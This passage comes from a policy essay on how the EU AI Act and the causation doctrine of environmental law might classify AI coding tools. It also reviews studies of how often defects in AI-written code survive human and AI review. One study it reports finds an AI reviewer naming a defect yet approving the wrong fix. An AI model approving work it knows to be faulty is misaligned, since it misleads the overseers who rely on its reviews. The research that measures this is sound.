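The potential harm is still large. Suppose the tool leaves an exception for carers out of a bill on disability benefits, and the parliament passes the bill. The tool would not be on the list even though it wrote the rule for every carer, while an AI system that decides whether one carer is eligible under that rule would be. The Commission's position is easier to defend here than with police reports, because legislators debate a bill in public and can amend it before it affects anyone.

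The Commission could later add legislative drafting to the high-risk uses in Annex III, since one of the annex's eight areas includes "democratic processes". Two of the criteria in Article 7(2), the number of people affected and their inability to opt out, would favour adding it. Legislators can easily reject a draft, which would count against adding it.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission, in its annual review published on 22 May 2026, found it premature to amend the list. The issues the Commission will monitor include AI systems intended to develop malware, so it is at least watching one group of tools because of the kind of code they write.

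### The code of a recruitment system

An AI system that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but the coding assistant that wrote its software appears not to be, because it does not itself select anyone.

The Commission's treatment of job descriptions weakens this argument. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen is exempt. A tool that works out the necessary qualifications itself does not see applications or select anyone either, but the Commission considers it high-risk because the qualifications in a job description can strongly influence who succeeds.

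A coding assistant can also influence hiring decisions. Suppose a recruiter asks it for a program that scores CVs, without saying how to score them, and the assistant subtracts points for every gap in employment. People who took time off to raise children would lose points because of a criterion that no human chose. The assistant has had at least as much influence as the tool that wrote the job description. A regulator could still distinguish the two, because the provider of the job-description tool intends it for recruitment, while a coding assistant's provider usually has no particular use in mind.

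The scoring program may not be covered either. If it only adds and subtracts points by fixed rules, it is probably not an AI system under the Act's definition, for the same reason as the pump's dosing routine. An AI system that applied the same criterion to the same CVs would be high-risk. Anti-discrimination and other laws would still apply to the employer.

### Is the line in the right place?

The best argument for the Commission's approach is that providers must classify a tool before they sell it, when they know its task and intended users but not which sentence will be wrong or what will depend on it. A test based on possible harm would also cover a very wide range of software, including search engines, translation tools and word processors, which can all introduce an error into a judgment. Making all of them high-risk would impose heavy costs for little benefit in most cases.

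Human accountability is a less convincing reason for leaving the other documents off the list. A lawyer signs the brief, an officer signs the report, and legislators vote on the bill, but a judge signs the judgment too, and the Commission gives human review no weight when it decides whether a drafting tool is on the list.

The best objection is that a tool's distance from the decision is a poor guide to whether its errors will survive. A judge is likely to examine a draft's legal reasoning closely, and the losing party can appeal against it. The same judge may take a transcript or a police report as given, and an appeal court may work from the same documents. An error in a transcript or report could then pass through more stages than an error in the reasoning, with less scrutiny at each. High-risk status would require a transcription tool to meet accuracy standards, and accuracy is easier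 to measure in a transcript than in a legal argument.

The objection is much weaker for briefs and bills, which usually face opponents who want to find mistakes. It also doesn't require the high-risk tier to cover all office software. The Commission could add two narrow uses to the high-risk list, official court transcripts and police reports, because both belong to areas already in Annex III. It would first have to show that they pose at least as much risk as the uses already on the list.

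## Indirect effects: when a later actor breaks the causal chain

In the pump example, an engineer, a manufacturer and an outside assessor make decisions between the coding assistant's output and the patient's overdose. The overdose still counts as an effect of the assistant unless those decisions break the causal chain. Environmental lawyers have argued about such chains for decades, and two supreme courts recently reached opposite results. The UK Supreme Court held in 2024 that the environmental assessment of an oil well must cover the emissions from burning the oil, while the US Supreme Court held in 2025 that the assessment of a railway need not cover the oil drilling and refining it would make possible.

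### Finch: the oil well

A developer asked Surrey County Council, in southern England, for permission to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill over 20 years. A project of this size needs an environmental impact assessment, which must cover its "direct and indirect significant effects", including those on the climate. The developer counted only the greenhouse gases that the site itself would emit. The council accepted this and gave permission without considering the emissions from burning the oil elsewhere.

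Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision. The High Court held that the law did not require the council to assess those emissions. The Court of Appeal thought it was for the council to judge whether the link between the well and the burning was close enough.

In *R (on the application of Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court split three to two on whether the emissions from burning oil from a well were effects of the well. All five justices rejected the Court of Appeal's approach, because it would allow two councils to give opposite answers on the same facts. Lord Leggatt, writing for the majority, held that the emissions were effects of the well. Both sides agreed that someone would inevitably refine and burn the oil if the project went ahead, and that an established method could estimate the resulting emissions. The council had produced such an estimate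 for the case.

The distance between the well and the place where the oil burns made no difference. Indirect effects often occur far from their source, and greenhouse gases affect the climate in the same way wherever they enter the air. The UK government's policy of encouraging domestic oil production was relevant to whether the council should approve the well, but the council still had to know the consequences before deciding, and it could then approve the well even if it was harmful.

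The High Court judge had argued that refining breaks the chain because the fuel people burn is a different product from the crude oil that comes out of the ground. The judge feared that the assessment of a steelworks would otherwise have to cover the emissions of every car and aircraft containing its steel. Lord Leggatt answered that steel has many possible uses, so an authority could reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate is possible. A steel part built into a car also becomes part of a different type of object, whereas refining does not change the basic nature of oil or its intended use.

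Lord Sales dissented, and Lord Richards agreed with him. In their view, even an indirect effect must be an effect "of the project", which on a natural reading does not include emissions from later use of the oil. Lord Sales also argued that central governments deal with these emissions through national policy, and that it would be constitutionally inappropriate for a local planning authority to take control of the matter based on its own views.

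### Public Citizen: the Mexican trucks

The American test comes from the Supreme Court's *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004). Since 1982, a moratorium had kept Mexican trucking companies from getting new permits to operate inside the United States. The President could lift the moratorium, and in 2001 he announced plans to do so. Congress then barred the federal truck-safety agency from processing Mexican applications until the agency had issued new safety rules.

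The agency studied the effects of the extra roadside inspections under its rules but not the exhaust from the trucks. Opponents argued that the exhaust was an indirect effect of the rules because the trucks' entry depended on the rules and was foreseeable.

The Court unanimously disagreed. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires "a reasonably close causal relationship" between an action and its effect, so it was not enough that the trucks could not have entered "but for" the rules. The Court compared this requirement with proximate cause, the tort doctrine that limits a person's liability for remote consequences.

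The agency had to register every company that met the safety and insurance requirements, and it could not overrule the President. Studying the exhaust therefore could not have changed its decision. The Court held that when limited legal authority leaves an agency with "no ability to prevent a certain effect", the agency is not a legally relevant cause of that effect.

### Seven County: the railway

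Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to connect the oil fields of the Uinta Basin to the national network, so that trains could carry crude oil to refineries in Louisiana, Texas and elsewhere. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railway lines, prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to the extracts from the Court's opinion in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. The Board acknowledged that the railway would foreseeably lead to more drilling and estimated the emissions from burning the oil, but it did not examine the effects of drilling and refining in detail.

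Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for them (Kranz and Perls, 2025, *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*). The court reasoned that the Board could refuse the railway if its environmental harm outweighed its benefits, and that the railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production.

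The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 29 May 2025. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* records a vote of 8–0, with Justice Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Kavanaugh wrote for five justices, and the other three agreed with the result but not all the reasoning.

Kavanaugh treated the oil wells and refineries as separate projects. A separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation", even if its effects are foreseeable. The railway's own effects would still count if they occurred later or far away, as when polluted run-off harms fish many miles downstream. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) interprets this as distinguishing effects that need no further action by anyone else from effects that come from separate projects.

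Kavanaugh also relied on the limits of the Board's authority. Other agencies regulate drilling and refining, and a railway generally has to carry any lawful cargo customers bring. Like the truck-safety agency, the Board could not prevent the effects in question. Courts must also give "substantial deference" to an agency's decision about how far its study should extend. Kranz and Perls point out that this leaves agencies free to study more than the minimum.

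An exception applies to projects so closely connected in time and place that they are really one project. The Court's example is a ski resort and a housing development built next to each other at the same time. Without this exception, an agency could avoid a full study by dividing a large project into small pieces.

Justice Sotomayor's concurrence, which Justices Kagan and Jackson joined, is narrower. Sotomayor would first ask whether the agency's governing law allows it to reject or change a project because of a particular harm. The agency need not study the harm if it lacks that power, but if it has the power, a court would consider whether it reasonably judged the harm too remote. The Board had no power to reject the railway over what its trains would carry, so the case ended at the first step. An agency with broader powers could lose under this approach, even if a separate company caused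 the harm.

The US and UK results are easier to reconcile under the US concurrence than under the majority opinion. English law required the council to consider the climate effects when it decided on the well, so the information could have affected its decision. The majority opinions conflict more directly, because Lord Leggatt did not think a separately owned refinery broke the chain between the well and the burning of the oil, while Kavanaugh treated refineries as separate projects that did.

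### The objection from ordinary foreseeability

Tort law often holds people responsible for what others foreseeably do next. Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) gives the example of a landlord who refuses to repair the lock on a tenant's door and may be liable if a burglar breaks in. Even a trivial act can create liability, so a person who unlatches a gate and lets a bull into a crowded fairground is responsible for the injuries. NEPA requires agencies to study effects, not pay damages, so there seems to be less reason to define causation narrowly under NEPA than in tort law.

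Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, adds in The Regulatory Review's *A Missed Opportunity to Clarify NEPA Law* that the Board readily followed the causal chain when it counted an oil boom among the railway's benefits. The Court's ski-resort example is also awkward. As Legal Planet notes, the housing in the original case would have stood on private land under state and local regulation, so another regulator's authority did not prevent the resort and the housing from forming one project.

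The best defence of the majority is practical. An assessor has to predict what others will do and could keep tracing further effects almost indefinitely, whereas a tort court looks back from an injury that has already happened. Kavanaugh warned against making a modest project "a scapegoat for everything that ensues".

This justifies some limit, but not the rule that a later project breaks the causal chain no matter how predictable it is. The argument from the agency's lack of power is stronger. Farber accepts that the scope of a study should depend on what the agency has to consider in its final decision.

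The lock example resembles the login page from the first section. A coding assistant that leaves out a limit on password attempts makes a later break-in easier, and a reasonable developer would expect an attacker to exploit the gap. Under ordinary tort principles, the attacker's choice would not necessarily break the causal chain.

### Rulings since 2025 and the status of the US definitions

Lower courts have applied the decision broadly. ACOEL (2025), an association of environmental lawyers, describes two D.C. Circuit rulings, both called *Sierra Club v. FERC*, that rejected challenges to gas pipelines. In one, the court found that the federal energy regulator had "reasonably" limited its study to a border facility and did not have to examine separate projects upstream and downstream. In the other, it declared that "the era of searching NEPA review is over", or should be. Global ELR's *One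 Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2026) reports that courts have also extended the decision's principles to the shorter environmental assessments.

The closest American counterpart to *Finch* is the Department of the Interior's June 2025 approval of the expansion of the Bull Mountains coal mine in Montana. Kranz and Perls report that the Department said it did not have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because "the Department has no control" over combustion. The burning of coal is about as predictable as the burning of oil, but the Department relied on *Seven County* to reach the opposite conclusion from Lord Leggatt's.

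The Court's decision is open to dispute. Jessica Wentz argues in Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) that the agencies responsible for fossil fuels on public land have much broader powers than the railway board, and that courts should still expect them to consider emissions from the fuels' later use. Paterson (2026), in *After Cumulative Effects*, is less optimistic and argues that the Court has replaced the foreseeability test with one based on each agency's jurisdiction.

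The parties in *Public Citizen* relied on definitions of direct and indirect effects that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 under an order from President Carter. Those definitions no longer have legal force. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit concluded in another case that the Council had no authority to make binding rules, as Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) recounts. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025, and the Council then removed the regulations, effective 11 April 2025.

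Each agency now follows its own procedures, which many rewrote in mid-2025. Harvard EELP's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that the Council issued nonbinding guidance in September 2025 that agencies need not analyse other projects that are separate in time or place. Reasonable foreseeability remains in the statute itself, where Congress added it in 2023. In the UK, the regulations that the Supreme Court applied in Finch include the words "direct and indirect".

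### Four tests for a coding tool

The cases suggest four tests for deciding whether a later harm counts as an effect of an earlier action. Three come from Finch: whether the later use is inevitable, whether anyone can estimate its effects, and whether the product becomes something different before that use. The fourth, from the American cases, is whether another regulator controls the later use.

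These tests can help compare the general coding assistant from the pump example with a code generator that its provider sells only to infusion pump makers.

| Test | General coding assistant | Generator for infusion pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Most code never reaches a pump | Nearly all finished code goes into pumps |
| Estimability | Provider does not know the mix of uses in advance | Provider knows the use and can test for it |
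| Transformation | Code has no common purpose | Code keeps the purpose for which the provider sold the tool |
| Another regulator's control | Covers pumps but not a bakery's website | Covers every pump on the market |

#### Inevitability

When the provider releases the general assistant, nobody can say whether a particular customer will use it for a game or a pump. With enough customers, though, it is practically certain that some of its code will end up in a medical device, just as some steel will end up in aircraft. This is not enough to make the assistant resemble oil, because the majority in Finch relied on the fact that all of the oil would burn.

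The pump generator is much closer to oil, because all its code, apart from prototypes that manufacturers abandon, ends up in pumps. But burning oil always releases greenhouse gases, while a dosing routine harms patients only if it contains a fault that nobody catches. A regulator that applied the test strictly would find that even the pump generator fails it. The test is therefore useful for software only if it requires the dangerous use, rather than the harm, to be inevitable.

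#### Estimability

For oil, the calculation is roughly the amount of fuel multiplied by the emissions from each unit. A similar calculation for the pump generator needs more terms:

expected injuries = routines × share with a dangerous fault × share of those faults that checks miss × injuries per missed fault.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the tool writes 400 dosing routines, 2% contain a dangerous fault, and the manufacturers' checks miss 5% of those faults. The expected number of faulty routines that reach patients is 400 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.4. The provider can count its customers and measure the fault rate itself, for example by testing whether the tool handles weights in pounds. It would need the manufacturers' help to estimate how many routines the tool writes and what share of faults their checks miss. To find how much harm the tool adds, an assessor would also have to subtract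 the injuries from faults that human programmers would have introduced without it.

For the general assistant, the provider would have to repeat the calculation for every kind of host system and add up the results, because even the share of dangerous faults would differ between systems. It cannot do this reliably without knowing how customers use the code, which is the difficulty Lord Leggatt saw with steel.

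#### Transformation

Taken literally, this test makes both tools resemble steel, because a dosing routine becomes part of a pump just as a steel part becomes part of a car. But Lord Leggatt also considered whether processing changes a product's intended use. Compiling the pump generator's code, which translates it into instructions the pump's processor can run, is more like refining. The routine is meant to calculate doses both before and after the manufacturer compiles it.

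The same is true of a dosing routine that the general assistant writes at an engineer's request, and the two routines could be identical. The general assistant resembles steel because its output as a whole has no common purpose, although an individual routine may have a very specific one. An engineer who substantially rewrites the routine weakens the connection, whichever tool produced it.

#### Control by another regulator

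Kavanaugh's reasoning would favour leaving out the harms of both tools, because the pump is another company's project and medical-device regulators oversee it. An exception might apply if the generator's provider and a manufacturer developed a particular pump together, because their work could then form a single project.

This test tends to favour the opposite result from the other three. Medical-device law covers every pump that contains the generator's code, so the generator's provider has the best argument for leaving its harms to someone else, even though the generator is the tool that most resembles oil. The general assistant also writes code that no product regulator examines, such as login pages for bakeries. Lord Sales's argument about local and central government would lead to much the same result, because it leaves later harms to the body that already makes policy about them.

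The argument depends on how well the other regulator does its work. Kranz and Perls criticise the Supreme Court for assuming that other agencies will study what the railway board leaves out, since most federal environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time. Device regulation has a similar gap because it examines each product separately.

Applying *Public Citizen* to risk tiers would also be circular. The case concerned an agency whose powers Congress had already fixed, whereas lawmakers who design risk tiers decide what powers a regulator will have. They can't settle whether to regulate a coding tool by observing that nobody has the power to do so yet. Sotomayor's version has the same limitation, though it makes clear that the answer depends on the governing law and not on a natural break in the causal chain. Who should be responsible is a separate question from whether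 the tool contributed to the harm.

### Where the comparison with steel fails

A steelworks usually has little contact with its steel after selling it, but a provider that runs a coding assistant on its own servers receives every request, and the request may reveal how the code will be used. An engineer who asks for a routine that converts micrograms per kilogram per minute into a pump rate has more or less revealed that the code is for an infusion pump. The provider could design the assistant to ask which units the pump accepts, add a test with weights in pounds, or refuse the request.

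The general provider's best defence is its uncertainty about how the assistant will be used. That uncertainty is real at release, but very little may remain by the time the assistant writes the routine, which weakens the defence. A regulator could therefore keep the general assistant in a low tier but require extra care when a request clearly concerns a dangerous use. The distinction between oil and steel does not suggest this option, because it classifies a material once, before anyone has used it.

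Providers can also set terms of use that forbid customers from putting the code into medical devices, or allow it only after independent verification. The truck-safety agency in *Public Citizen* had to register every qualified company, and the railway had to carry oil if a customer brought it. A software provider ordinarily has more freedom to turn a customer away, so it can't excuse itself by claiming it was powerless.

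In the same judgment, the Court also considered clean-air rules that set a stricter test of control. An agency had to count indirect emissions only if it could "practicably control" them and would keep that control through a continuing responsibility. A provider controls the assistant's answers and can improve the next version, but it has no such control over a routine already installed in a pump. Under this test, the provider would be responsible for how the assistant writes dosing code but not for whether a hospital installs the corrected software.

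All of this depends on what the provider can see and enforce. An engineer may ask for a function that multiplies three numbers and never mention a patient. A contract may prevent the provider from inspecting a customer's code. If the provider publishes the model for anyone to download, customers can run it on their own computers, and the comparison with steel becomes nearly exact. Terms of use may have little effect on developers who already ignore their own employers' bans on AI assistants.

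If responsibility depended on what a provider knows, providers would also have a reason to avoid finding out. Tort law offers a way around this, because liability can depend on what a reasonable person would have foreseen, not only on what the defendant noticed. A provider whose assistant receives an explicit request for an infusion-pump routine could then be responsible for treating it as one, even if no employee reads it.

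## Detection: how often errors in AI-written work survive review

The estimate of injuries from the infusion-pump code generator depended on how many faults get past every check. The same calculation works for any kind of artifact:

escaped defects = N × p × (1 − d)

Here N is the number of artifacts, p is the chance that an artifact contains a serious defect, and d is the share of those defects that reviews and tests catch before use. Suppose AI tools write 10,000 changes to a company's software, 2% of them contain a serious defect, and the company's checks catch 95% of those defects. The checks then miss 10 of the 200 defects (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10).

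The tool's provider mainly influences p, while the company that uses the tool mainly determines d. If a second company used the same tool for the same work without any checks, all 200 defects would escape, 20 times as many as at the first company. Even a small drop in d matters when d is high. If the first company's checks caught 90% of defects instead of 95%, 20 would escape, the same number as if the tool had produced twice as many defects.

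Most companies rely on several checks. If reviewers catch 80% of the defects and tests catch 75% of the rest, d is 1 − (0.20 × 0.25) = 95%. But an engineer who forgets that the infusion pump accepts pounds will probably also write tests that use only kilograms. If the tests catch nothing that the reviewers missed, d stays at 80% and 40 defects escape.

### How often AI-written code is faulty

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 programming tasks from 150 real security vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project, along with varying amounts of the code around it, and asked six leading AI agents to write the missing code. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack succeeded.

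The code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, depending on the agent, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and resisted attack in only 25.1% of them. These results show that code can work well and still be insecure. They don't mean that p is 75% in ordinary programming, because Wu and colleagues picked places where earlier developers had already made a serious mistake, and they favoured difficult ones.

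In one task, the agent Kimi-K3 rebuilt a feature for importing files. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a bug, and passed all 14 hidden functionality tests. But it failed all four security tests because it used a parser setting that lets an uploaded file create dangerous objects inside the program. Two other agents chose the safe setting.

Wu and colleagues then added one sentence to the instructions asking for secure code. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other agents improved by about 16 percentage points, but a fourth barely changed. The added sentence helped least where security depends on an unstated rule, such as which data a page may reveal. The missing limit on password attempts in the login example is a similar fault, because a developer who asks for a login page may not mention a limit.

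The value of p also depends on the surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave five models the same tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and resisted a known attack in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. The average drop across the five models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. A provider that tests its assistant on clean code could therefore underestimate how often it fails in a customer's old, untidy project.

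Surveys of existing code give lower figures than these tests. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Scanners found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of them. Scanners can miss real flaws and flag harmless code, so this isn't a clean estimate of p either. eu-LISA describes a 2021 experiment in which about 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions were vulnerable, but Copilot was then far weaker than today's agents.

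### Comparisons with human programmers

The risk a tool adds depends on how its error rate compares with that of human programmers, and the evidence on this is mixed.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compares 787,562 functions written by people with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of them. Automated scanners found more security problems, and more severe ones, in the AI versions in Python and Java. In C, the human versions had more of the high-severity problems. The models in the main comparison are now old. The paper also tests the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks from a set selected because such code often has problems. The scanners flagged defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third.

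Studies of real projects can follow what happens after review. Developers usually propose a change as a "pull request", which others can review before someone merges it into the software. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) tracked merged pull requests from five AI agents in popular open-source projects in late 2024 and 2025. They looked for later changes that fixed the same files, then used human annotators and an AI judge to confirm that each one corrected the original change.

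Of the agents' merged changes, 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. In the period when the researchers could compare both groups, the rate was 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This is one of the closest available estimates of p × (1 − d), the share of changes with a defect that escapes review. But it counts defects of any severity and leaves out those that nobody noticed within a month, which probably include many security flaws. It also doesn't show whether the agents wrote worse code, because weaker review would have the same effect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite another study in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

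*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found instead that human changes were slightly more likely than agents' changes to have introduced a bug. The study identified repairs by searching for words such as "crash" and "fix", then traced each repair back to the change that had caused the bug. Keywords are a cruder guide than confirmed fixes, so the result of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues deserves more weight, but neither study suggests that agents are many times worse than people.

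### Code for cars and aircraft

Makers of safety-critical software follow strict coding rules, and several researchers have tested whether AI-written code complies with them. A high compliance score can be misleading.

In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) used code from AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier, to test an assistant for car software. They had AI models write 822 functions for which the company already had human-written production code, and counted violations of rules inspired by industry standards.

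| Average violations of coding rules per function | AI models | AUMOVIO's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1.22 to 1.80 | 2.45 |
| C++ | 1.25 to 2.88 | 0.84 |

The researchers warn against concluding from the C results that the models beat the engineers. The models put safety checks almost everywhere, and the scanner counted each one in their favor. The engineers often left out a check because another part of the program had already done it, which the scanner could not detect. Unnecessary checks also take up memory and make timing harder to predict in a small device. The researchers did not test whether any of the functions worked, so their results don't give a value for p.

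An earlier and much smaller test had a similar problem. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Umer, 2025) asked five free chatbots for code that fully complied with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical systems. The scanner found between 13 and 67 violations in each answer. DeepSeek's answer had the fewest violations but did not compile. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of example data. The chatbots, which included GPT-4o, are also well behind current models.

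A more practical use of such tests is to help reviewers. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues gave six older models four safety-related driving tasks and catalogued the most frequent faults for people who review such code. A catalogue like this could raise d even if p stayed the same.

### Whether human review weakens

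In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) analysed 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that projects had accepted, and concluded that acceptance did not reliably reflect the quality of the code.

Reviewers may also become less careful as they get used to a tool. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers of agents' pull requests through 11,429 reviews in 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviewing period to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient toward all code.

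Yu and colleagues think habit and workload are the most likely explanation, but they could not measure the quality of the code. If the agents improved, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on. The reviewers who became more approving also reduced their comments the most, which fits either explanation.

The best evidence on volume comes from a single software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Ten months later it had nearly done so, and it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and more reviewers approved changes without comment.

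Even so, the company's developers did not undo or fix merged changes at a higher rate. This is evidence against the assumption that lighter human review must let more defects through. Automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, may have caught defects that people missed, or the AI tools may have written better code. Some defects may also not have surfaced yet. If output doubles, a constant rate still means twice as many defects escape review.

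*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research and development, AI-written pull requests typically received review less often than others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may come from a few very productive people. For contributors who merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell below 30%.

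In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers link larger and more numerous AI-written changes to fatigue and to shallow or missed reviews. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) say that polished code can make reviewers less careful, while suspicion of AI leads to slower and deeper review.

Suspicion of AI-written work can also be misplaced. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. AI had written all the fixes, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a person had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human fix. The experiment measured preferences and did not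 test whether suspicious reviewers find more faults.

Experiments that could show how often errors in AI-written work survive review remain small or old. In a 2023 study summarised by eu-LISA, people with an AI assistant were more likely to write insecure code than people without one, and their trust in the assistant led them to check its work less. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026), eight doctoral students repaired vulnerable programs with and without AI. Two of the 16 repairs made without AI passed the visible tests but failed the security tests, compared with none of the 16 made with it. The sample is far too small to draw a conclusion, and the researchers plan a larger trial with about 60 freelance developers.

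### AI tools as reviewers

If people can't review code fast enough, companies can use another AI tool to review it. How much this helps depends on whether that tool can determine what the code is supposed to do.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for a bug planted in each of five short programs. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, partly because some bugs broke a professional convention that nobody could infer from the code. One program scheduled aircraft maintenance only after a plane had reached both its hours limit and its cycle limit, when either should have been enough. The dosing routine has the same kind of fault. Nothing in it shows that the pump also accepts pounds, so a reviewer has to learn that from the pump's specification.

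Sun and colleagues asked agents to review vulnerable code that the agents had just written. The agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases on average, so about three in ten flaws would have survived a separate review. In a real project, the reviewing agent would also have to find the vulnerable code among much more sound code.

Reviewers can also find a defect and still approve the work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on fixes that looked plausible but were wrong. At one setting, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong fixes, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The paper suggests that such a reviewer may have decided that the instructions did not require the missing behaviour. For d, a defect that a reviewer names but approves still counts as having escaped.

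A different model may catch more errors than the one that wrote the code, but the gain is limited if both tend to make the same mistakes. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the best of six agents wrote working and secure code in 113 of the 450 tasks. At least one agent did so in 198 tasks, and all six failed on the other 252. Multiplying their failure rates suggests that at least one would have succeeded in about 340 tasks if their failures had been independent, so the agents tended to fail on the same tasks. These tests measured how well models write code, and a model may review better than it writes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) also raises the concern that reviewers share blind spots, but the researchers could not measure them because they did not know which changes were really defective.

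Zinovyeva and colleagues gave AUMOVIO's developers a checking tool they could run themselves, instead of letting the agent decide whether to run it. They wrote that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". During a two-week trial, the nine developers also used the tool on human-written code. Only one said the assistant's code always followed the rules.

### Court documents and known incidents

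In court cases, the other side often acts as an extra reviewer, as it did with Judge Wingate's order and the New York filings. But errors can survive even when everyone involved has a strong reason to look for them, as the nonexistent case in Wingate's corrected order shows.

We can't reliably estimate d from these cases because courts and journalists can count only the false citations that someone caught, and the estimate also requires the number that nobody caught. Detection also depends on the type of error. Anyone can find out that a case doesn't exist by looking it up, but a reader has to know or read a real case to notice that a brief misstates it. The printed copies that Wingate's staff now attach would expose an invented case immediately, but they would expose a misread one only if somebody reads them.

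Wingate's order is also a documented case of flawed work from an AI-assisted draft taking effect. AI was certainly involved and probably invented at least some of the false material, though Wingate did not attribute any particular error to it.

The evidence for software incidents is thinner. Wu and colleagues mention reports of agent-written code that stored access keys without encryption or had broken login checks, and attackers exploited some of it. They don't give enough detail to show how much of the damage the AI's errors caused. The faults in the insulin app and the Ivenix pump have no known connection to AI. Even after a serious failure, companies may struggle to establish a connection to AI, because developers who use forbidden assistants have a reason not to record that they did.

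### Use where the stakes are high

Organisations with critical responsibilities are already adopting these tools or preparing to. In Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025), a software engineer describes working with the company's Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications there. Boeing does not say that the assistant's code goes into aircraft. AUMOVIO's developers tried their assistant on active production projects for cars. Sun and colleagues note that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the world's computing, has a formal policy for AI-assisted contributions. They also cite Google's report that agents generate 75% of its new code.

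eu-LISA, which runs the EU's border databases, concluded in June 2026 that the question for organisations is how to adopt AI coding tools, no longer whether to. It recommends mandatory review of AI-generated code, with automated scanning and a search for typical AI mistakes such as passwords written directly into the code. It does not say whether its own databases contain AI-written code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that government agencies are adopting such tools, so insecure code could reach valuable targets. None of these organisations has reported a failure caused by AI-written code in the sources above.

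### What remains unmeasured

The most important missing figure is how often serious defects in AI-written code reach critical systems in use. Open-source projects are easy to study, but few resemble the software in an infusion pump, which the maker must verify under device standards. Makers of such devices rarely publish their code or review records. Even at AUMOVIO, the researchers did not record whether developers kept the code the assistant wrote.

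A manufacturer could measure d by planting known faults in its code and counting how many its reviewers and tests find. A precise estimate takes many planted faults. If the checks catch 19 out of 20, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 75% to nearly 100%. In the first example, that range would mean between almost no escaped defects and 50. To show with 95% confidence that its checks catch at least 95% of such faults, the manufacturer would have to plant 59 and find every one. The planted faults would also have to resemble the ones AI tools make, including a missing conversion that looks normal in the code.

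## Tool qualification: classifying a tool by whether its output is checked

Aircraft makers have long used software tools whose mistakes could bring down an aircraft, and their standards set out when they may rely on such a tool without checking its output. Car makers and industrial manufacturers have similar rules. A manufacturer can either check a tool's output well enough to catch its errors (a high d in the formula for escaped defects) or show that the tool rarely makes them (a low p). The second route, tool qualification, means showing that engineers can trust a tool for a stated use in building a safety-related system.

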